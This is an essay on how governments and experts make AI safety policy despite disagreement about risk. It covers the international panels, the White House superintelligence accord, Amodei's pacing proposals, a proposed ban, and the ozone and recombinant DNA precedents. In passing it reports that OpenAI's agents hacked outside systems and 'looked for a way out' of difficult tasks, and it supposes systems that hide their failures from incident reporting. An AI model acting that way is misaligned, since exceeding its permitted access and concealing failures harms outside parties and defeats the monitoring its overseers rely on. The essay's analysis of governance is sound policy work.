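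The contributors agree on much of what AI can do and how people misuse it. Where they disagree, the report tends to describe the range of views. The first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This summary is honest, but it omits how many experts hold each view and why, so a minister could quote whichever view she preferred.

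The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies, discussed research priorities. They agreed on work in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after systems are in use. Rivals can agree on this work because better methods for testing or stopping an AI help all of them. The document contains much less about who should slow down or who should pay, and a consensus text has little room for dissent on such questions.

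The UN panel has the broadest membership and a mandate from governments. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 experts. The United States voted against the appointments. No more than two members may share a nationality or employer. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. It may assess evidence relevant to policy but may not prescribe policies.

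The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It covers seven areas, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. Covering them all may help poorer countries that care more about access to AI than about superintelligence, but it leaves less room to work through any one dispute. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report and helped write the Singapore Consensus, so their agreement with the *Preliminary Report* is not independent confirmation.

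António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the report by saying that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". But the panel's own warning about late evidence implies that governments may have to govern AI they don't fully understand.

It is hard to find a law that exists because of one of these panels. The best candidate is California's SB 53. Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report that drew on the Safety Report. Scott Wiener then revised the bill to follow the experts' recommendations on transparency, and Newsom signed it. But the legislature was already working on AI safety, and companies had made clear which duties they would fight. The UN panel presented its preliminary report just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next annual report is meant to inform a second dialogue in May 2027, so it is too early to say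 that the panel has failed.

### Independence and the climate precedent

A panel can reduce confusion only for people who trust it. After Nafeez Ahmed reported the UN panel's ties to donors who had financed AI companies, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the article's headline. The adversarial collaboration raises the same question about conflicts, because Open Philanthropy, which funded it, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The UN's acknowledgment doesn't show that its panel's findings are wrong, and few experts on frontier AI have no link to the companies or their funders. But a panel that governments set up to be independent should disclose such links before journalists find them, and members should step aside where they have a direct stake.

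The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the obvious model for the AI panels. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review. Its authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The AI panels could copy this vocabulary, although they would often have to admit that they can't quantify a risk.

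The IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This takes days of argument and can soften the wording, but afterwards no government can easily dismiss the findings as somebody else's opinion. The AI panels have more freedom and can publish faster, which matters because several generations of AI models would come out during an IPCC cycle of five to seven years. But the panels depend more on companies for evidence, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

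The history of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is not very encouraging for people who want to clarify a problem before acting on it. In its first report, in 1990, the panel said scientists would probably not detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still made a general promise to act when they signed the UN climate convention two years later. By 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal, but this certainty had not made governments keep their promise, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

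### When more science prolongs the dispute

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), by the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, argues that more research gives each side in a political dispute more evidence for its position. Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different bodies of sound evidence, and each side can choose the one that suits its values. One of his examples is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Years of study made scientists less certain about how fast water moves through the rock. Sarewitz concluded that people should first bring the conflict over values into the open and settle it politically, and that science can then help them reach the goals they have chosen.

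The response to the Hugging Face incident fits his account fairly well. There was good evidence for both explanations, neglected security and learned goals, and each supported a policy that some people already wanted. A longer investigation might have given both sides more evidence to cite.

The adversarial collaboration fits Sarewitz's account less well. Nobody in it favoured human extinction, and many of the sceptics also called the risk unacceptably high. The participants' values were close enough for them to agree on some policies, but their estimates of extinction risk stayed far apart. Sarewitz seems right that more discussion need not bring people together, but hidden values can't be the whole reason. People can also differ over what kind of evidence to trust.

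His remedy would help with questions that no experiment can answer, such as whether job losses or catastrophes should take priority, or who should have the power to stop a training run. But if Congress decided to accept at most a 1% chance of extinction from AI, it would still need to know whether the risk is closer to 0.12% or 20%.

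## Making policy without agreement on the problem

Legislators often vote on a law without settling the fundamental questions behind it. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree about fundamentals still make law together, and called the result an incompletely theorized agreement. One supporter of a law protecting endangered species may believe that people have duties to nature. Another may think ecosystems need the species to stay stable, and a third may hope that a rare plant will yield a medicine. All three can vote for the law without deciding who is right.

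Sunstein was mostly thinking of judges, who must decide a case whether or not they share a philosophy. Keeping quiet about their deeper reasons saves them time and leaves later judges room to learn more. But Sunstein acknowledged that people can agree on something unjust or mistaken, and if they never examine their reasons they may not notice.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. At the time, researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, often seemed at odds with those who worried about far more capable future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. One of their examples was protecting people's ability to make informed decisions. The first group might want this because online manipulation damages elections, and the second because a society that can't reason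 together will handle advanced AI badly.

These agreements tend to break when a case comes up that only some of the supporters' reasons cover. If the endangered species is a beetle that yields no medicine and that no ecosystem depends on, only the person who believes we have duties to nature still wants to save it. Rising costs also tend to break agreements, since the supporters with the weakest reasons leave first. Supporters may also disagree about when the job is done, and so become opponents without changing their minds about AI. Suppose a law requires companies to report AI incidents, and few are reported for two years. A supporter who expected reassurance will want to repeal the law, while one who expected early warnings may suspect that the systems have learned to hide their failures and ask for inspections.

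### Too early or too late

People can act sooner if they agree on a policy without first agreeing on the theory behind it, which matters if a technology gets harder to control with time. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on cars early in the twentieth century, which thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

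The Collingridge dilemma, which resembles the Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", is a good argument against waiting for clarity, because people may no longer be able to act by the time it comes. But it gives little support for acting on a guess. A government that had trusted the royal commission, for example, would have mistakenly regulated dust. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. By that standard, a reporting duty that expires unless legislators renew it is better than a permanent licensing system.

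In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed it. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory tests and a power to block releases, modeled on the US aviation regulator. He makes a similar argument about slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he says the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

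This is a reasonable account of how knowledge improved, but over the same three years, slowing down also came to mean giving up more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause in 2023 might not have taught researchers as much, but it would probably have meant giving up much less.

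### How much agreement each measure needs

Cheap measures need less agreement about the risk than expensive ones. The three people in the earlier example put the probability of a disaster costing 1,000 at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. A reporting duty that costs 0.02 and removes 5% of the risk is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.04%, so all three should support it. A ban that costs 50 and removes 90% of the risk is worth adopting only if the probability is above about 5.6%, so only the person who puts it at 20% should support the ban.

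Measures also differ in how many questions they let people leave open. The order and the entries in this table are an interpretation.

| Measure | Disputed question it avoids | Where the question returns |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and transparency | Whether advanced AI is dangerous at all | Someone has to define an incident, and later decide what the reports justify |
| Outside audits | Which danger matters most, since the auditor can check a company against its own promises | The company keeps its promises and the auditor thinks they are too weak |
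| Commitments triggered by test results | When dangerous abilities will arrive | The result is ambiguous, or the promised response turns out to be costly |
| Speed limits | Exactly which ability will be too dangerous | Someone has to decide how much delay is enough |
| A ban | How to make the technology safe | Almost at once, in the definition of what is banned and the conditions for lifting it |

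Commitments triggered by test results appeal to people who disagree about timing. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both promise stricter security once tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, though the second person expects not to have to act on that promise for decades.

Anthropic has had a policy of this kind since 2023. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out that the model would give such help. A less cautious company could have treated the same results as a pass.

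The US government faces the same choice when it tests models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the Commerce Department's AI centre evaluate models before public release. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, and worked with the company to strengthen their security before making them available.

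Officials can stop a model without a settled theory of AI risk, but they still need some view of how much danger is too much. Outsiders can't easily learn that view. In August the White House declined to publish the voluntary testing framework it had reviewed with the companies, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

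### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They differed over the scale of the risks but all accepted four layers of control, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that people fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts on them. Banks organise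 their risk management in much the same way.

The executives could sign for different reasons. Those who consider AI takeover a fantasy still don't want their companies' models breaking into other people's systems, and those who fear a takeover want to catch early signs of it. None of the four layers specifies a level of risk at which a company must stop.

The accord still addresses real failures. An internal checking team, for example, should have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard from the safety staff directly might have taken the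 warnings more seriously.

The signatories and their host described the accord in incompatible ways. Amodei called it "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Basu reports that David Sacks treated it as completing the task and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows both readings because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense but creates no legal duty to follow them.

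The companies have since added dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. So they will choose auditors before the standards are due. An auditor doesn't need a standard to check whether a monitor is switched on, but does need one to judge whether the monitoring is good enough. The disagreement about the size of the risk will then matter in practice again, because a company that expects catastrophes will want different standards from one that expects nuisances.

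### Amodei's five principles

Two months after he signed the accord, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would go much further. The proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* has five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A speed limit would keep AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. The last element is a broader limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

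Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would instead combine domestic rules with tighter controls on the chips China can buy or rent.

The most original part is the speed limit, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already sought something similar during the July 2026 debate, when they signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

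To see how a wait works, suppose each new model takes six months of work at the original speed and doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The table gives the month each model is finished.

| Model | No waiting period | Three-month waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 10.5 |
| Third | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 15 |

Without the wait, the company builds the second model at double speed in three months. With the wait, it does half the work in three months at the old speed and the rest in six weeks at double speed. By the fourth model, the delay has grown to almost four months. Progress still speeds up in both columns, so the rule slows the process, as intended, but doesn't stop it.

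Eli Lifland's more detailed model gives results of a similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland estimates that the company's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks would delay them by only two or three days, but thinks that figure is slightly too low.

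Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the plan falls far short. Amodei believes that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, while Lifland thinks they will need many years. The United States does not have nearly that large a lead over China, so he thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Both men can support a 90-day rule today, but they would disagree when the agency had to decide whether the wait should be 90 days or five years.

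The rule's wording would also reopen other disputes. The rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait. Someone would also have to decide whether using a model to check a colleague's code counts as enhancing the next model.

Critics have also questioned the reasoning behind the principles. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful work is enough to make AI safe, evaluators and waiting periods mainly restrain careless companies. If alignment needs discoveries nobody has made, even a perfectly careful company could build an AI it can't control. All five principles make sense in either case, which makes them useful as a compromise.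 The difference between the two cases would appear when evaluators reported that a model was unsafe and no one knew how to fix it.

Karpf's objection is about who decides. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators are effective because the government backs them with serious penalties. He was responding to the September essay, in which Anthropic volunteered to admit evaluators. The November outline would make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to block models, which answers much of his objection.

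Amodei and Lifland agree that the government should be able to block AI models, but that doesn't settle how officials would use the power. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers them to trusting each company to weigh the public's risk against its own benefit. Even if a procedure makes officials explain their decisions, they may still lack the evidence to assess the risks.

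Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would apply to these principles whatever their content. The draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices before it leaked in October is a more specific reason for suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the Obernolte-Trahan bill and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

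Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a different explanation for some of the draft's omissions. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". That may be an excuse, but it is plausible, since nobody had a tested way to write a limit on the pace of AI development into law. It can't explain why the rest of the draft was weak, because the idea of blocking a dangerous release is much older.

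The November essay also says that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. They fit Collingridge's advice fairly well, because if Congress regulates the wrong thing, a state legislature or a court can still respond to the harm that Congress missed.

### A ban until scientists agree

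In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They almost certainly shared little political theory, but the preamble mentioned economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, so they could support the prohibition for different reasons.

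The statement needed very little agreement as a public appeal, but turning it into law would require a great deal. The Sanders-Casar bill shows how quickly the definition of superintelligence becomes the main problem.

The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, so the ban would stay in force while experts disagreed. Companies that wanted to build superintelligence would have to persuade the doubters, which would give them a strong reason to fund safety research and share the results. People who think a mistake could be fatal have good reason to want the burden placed on developers.

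But the statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how much is enough. If half of the worried researchers in the AI Impacts survey changed their minds, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the field would still disagree, and it is unclear whether the rest would amount to a broad consensus. Someone like Yampolskiy might never agree, so requiring near-unanimity could make a temporary ban permanent. A looser requirement would let a majority accept a risk for everyone, even though majorities of experts have been wrong before.

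The ban also makes it hard to gather evidence that could produce the consensus. Researchers can test weaker systems and prove things about simplified ones, but the test that would convince most sceptics is to build a superintelligence and observe that it behaves well, which the ban forbids. Drug regulators solve a similar problem by allowing small supervised trials. But a supervised trial of superintelligence would require confidence that the laboratory could contain it, which is much of what the scientists were supposed to establish. Defenders of the ban can fairly answer that if there is no safe way to get the evidence, that is a reason not to build superintelligence.

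### Ozone and recombinant DNA

Governments have acted on incomplete science before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

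When the delegates met in Montreal, scientists knew the basic chemistry of ozone loss, but estimates of future loss had moved up and down for years. British scientists had reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and rival theories blamed chlorine, air currents and the solar cycle. Aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would implicate chlorine during the meeting. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later wrote that the delegates set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it.

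The protocol fits Collingridge's advice closely. It required governments to review the science at least every four years, and it let a large majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. By 1990 the parties had agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

Distrust didn't prevent the ozone treaty, although some European officials suspected that American companies wanted limits because they were ahead on substitutes. It helped a good deal that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs whether or not it trusted other countries. Sunstein, who compared the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, cited US government estimates that the cuts would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, for $21 billion in costs, even if it acted alone.

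No measure of AI corresponds to a tonne of CFCs. People disagreed about how much ozone a tonne would destroy, but hardly anyone thought that releasing less would make things worse. With AI, people disagree even about whether restrictions reduce the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some to increase it. CFC manufacturers could also sell a different coolant and keep their customers, whereas a company that stops building more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell, because the capability is what customers buy.

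Scientists acted on even less knowledge with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to pause some kinds of experiment, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how likely such bacteria were to escape and cause disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

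They replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities, and scientists would use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They postponed the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to test results borrows loosely from today's laboratory biosafety levels.

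The organisers got agreement partly by keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrating on laboratory accidents. The Soviet Union later secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme, and governments are still arguing about editing human embryos.

Asilomar is probably the better model for AI in terms of what was known, because the danger was hypothetical and the experts disagreed about it, but it is a worse model in most other respects. A weakened bacterium can do its job in the laboratory and die outside, whereas an AI agent too weak to escape may also be too weak to do the work its owner wants. OpenAI's agents also looked for a way out when a task got difficult, which bacteria don't do. In 1975 the biotechnology industry barely existed and most of the researchers worked at universities, so the NIH could withdraw money from those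 who broke its guidelines. The companies in the White House accord pay for their own research, so a government that wanted the same influence over them would have to control something else they need, such as chips, electricity or permission to sell.
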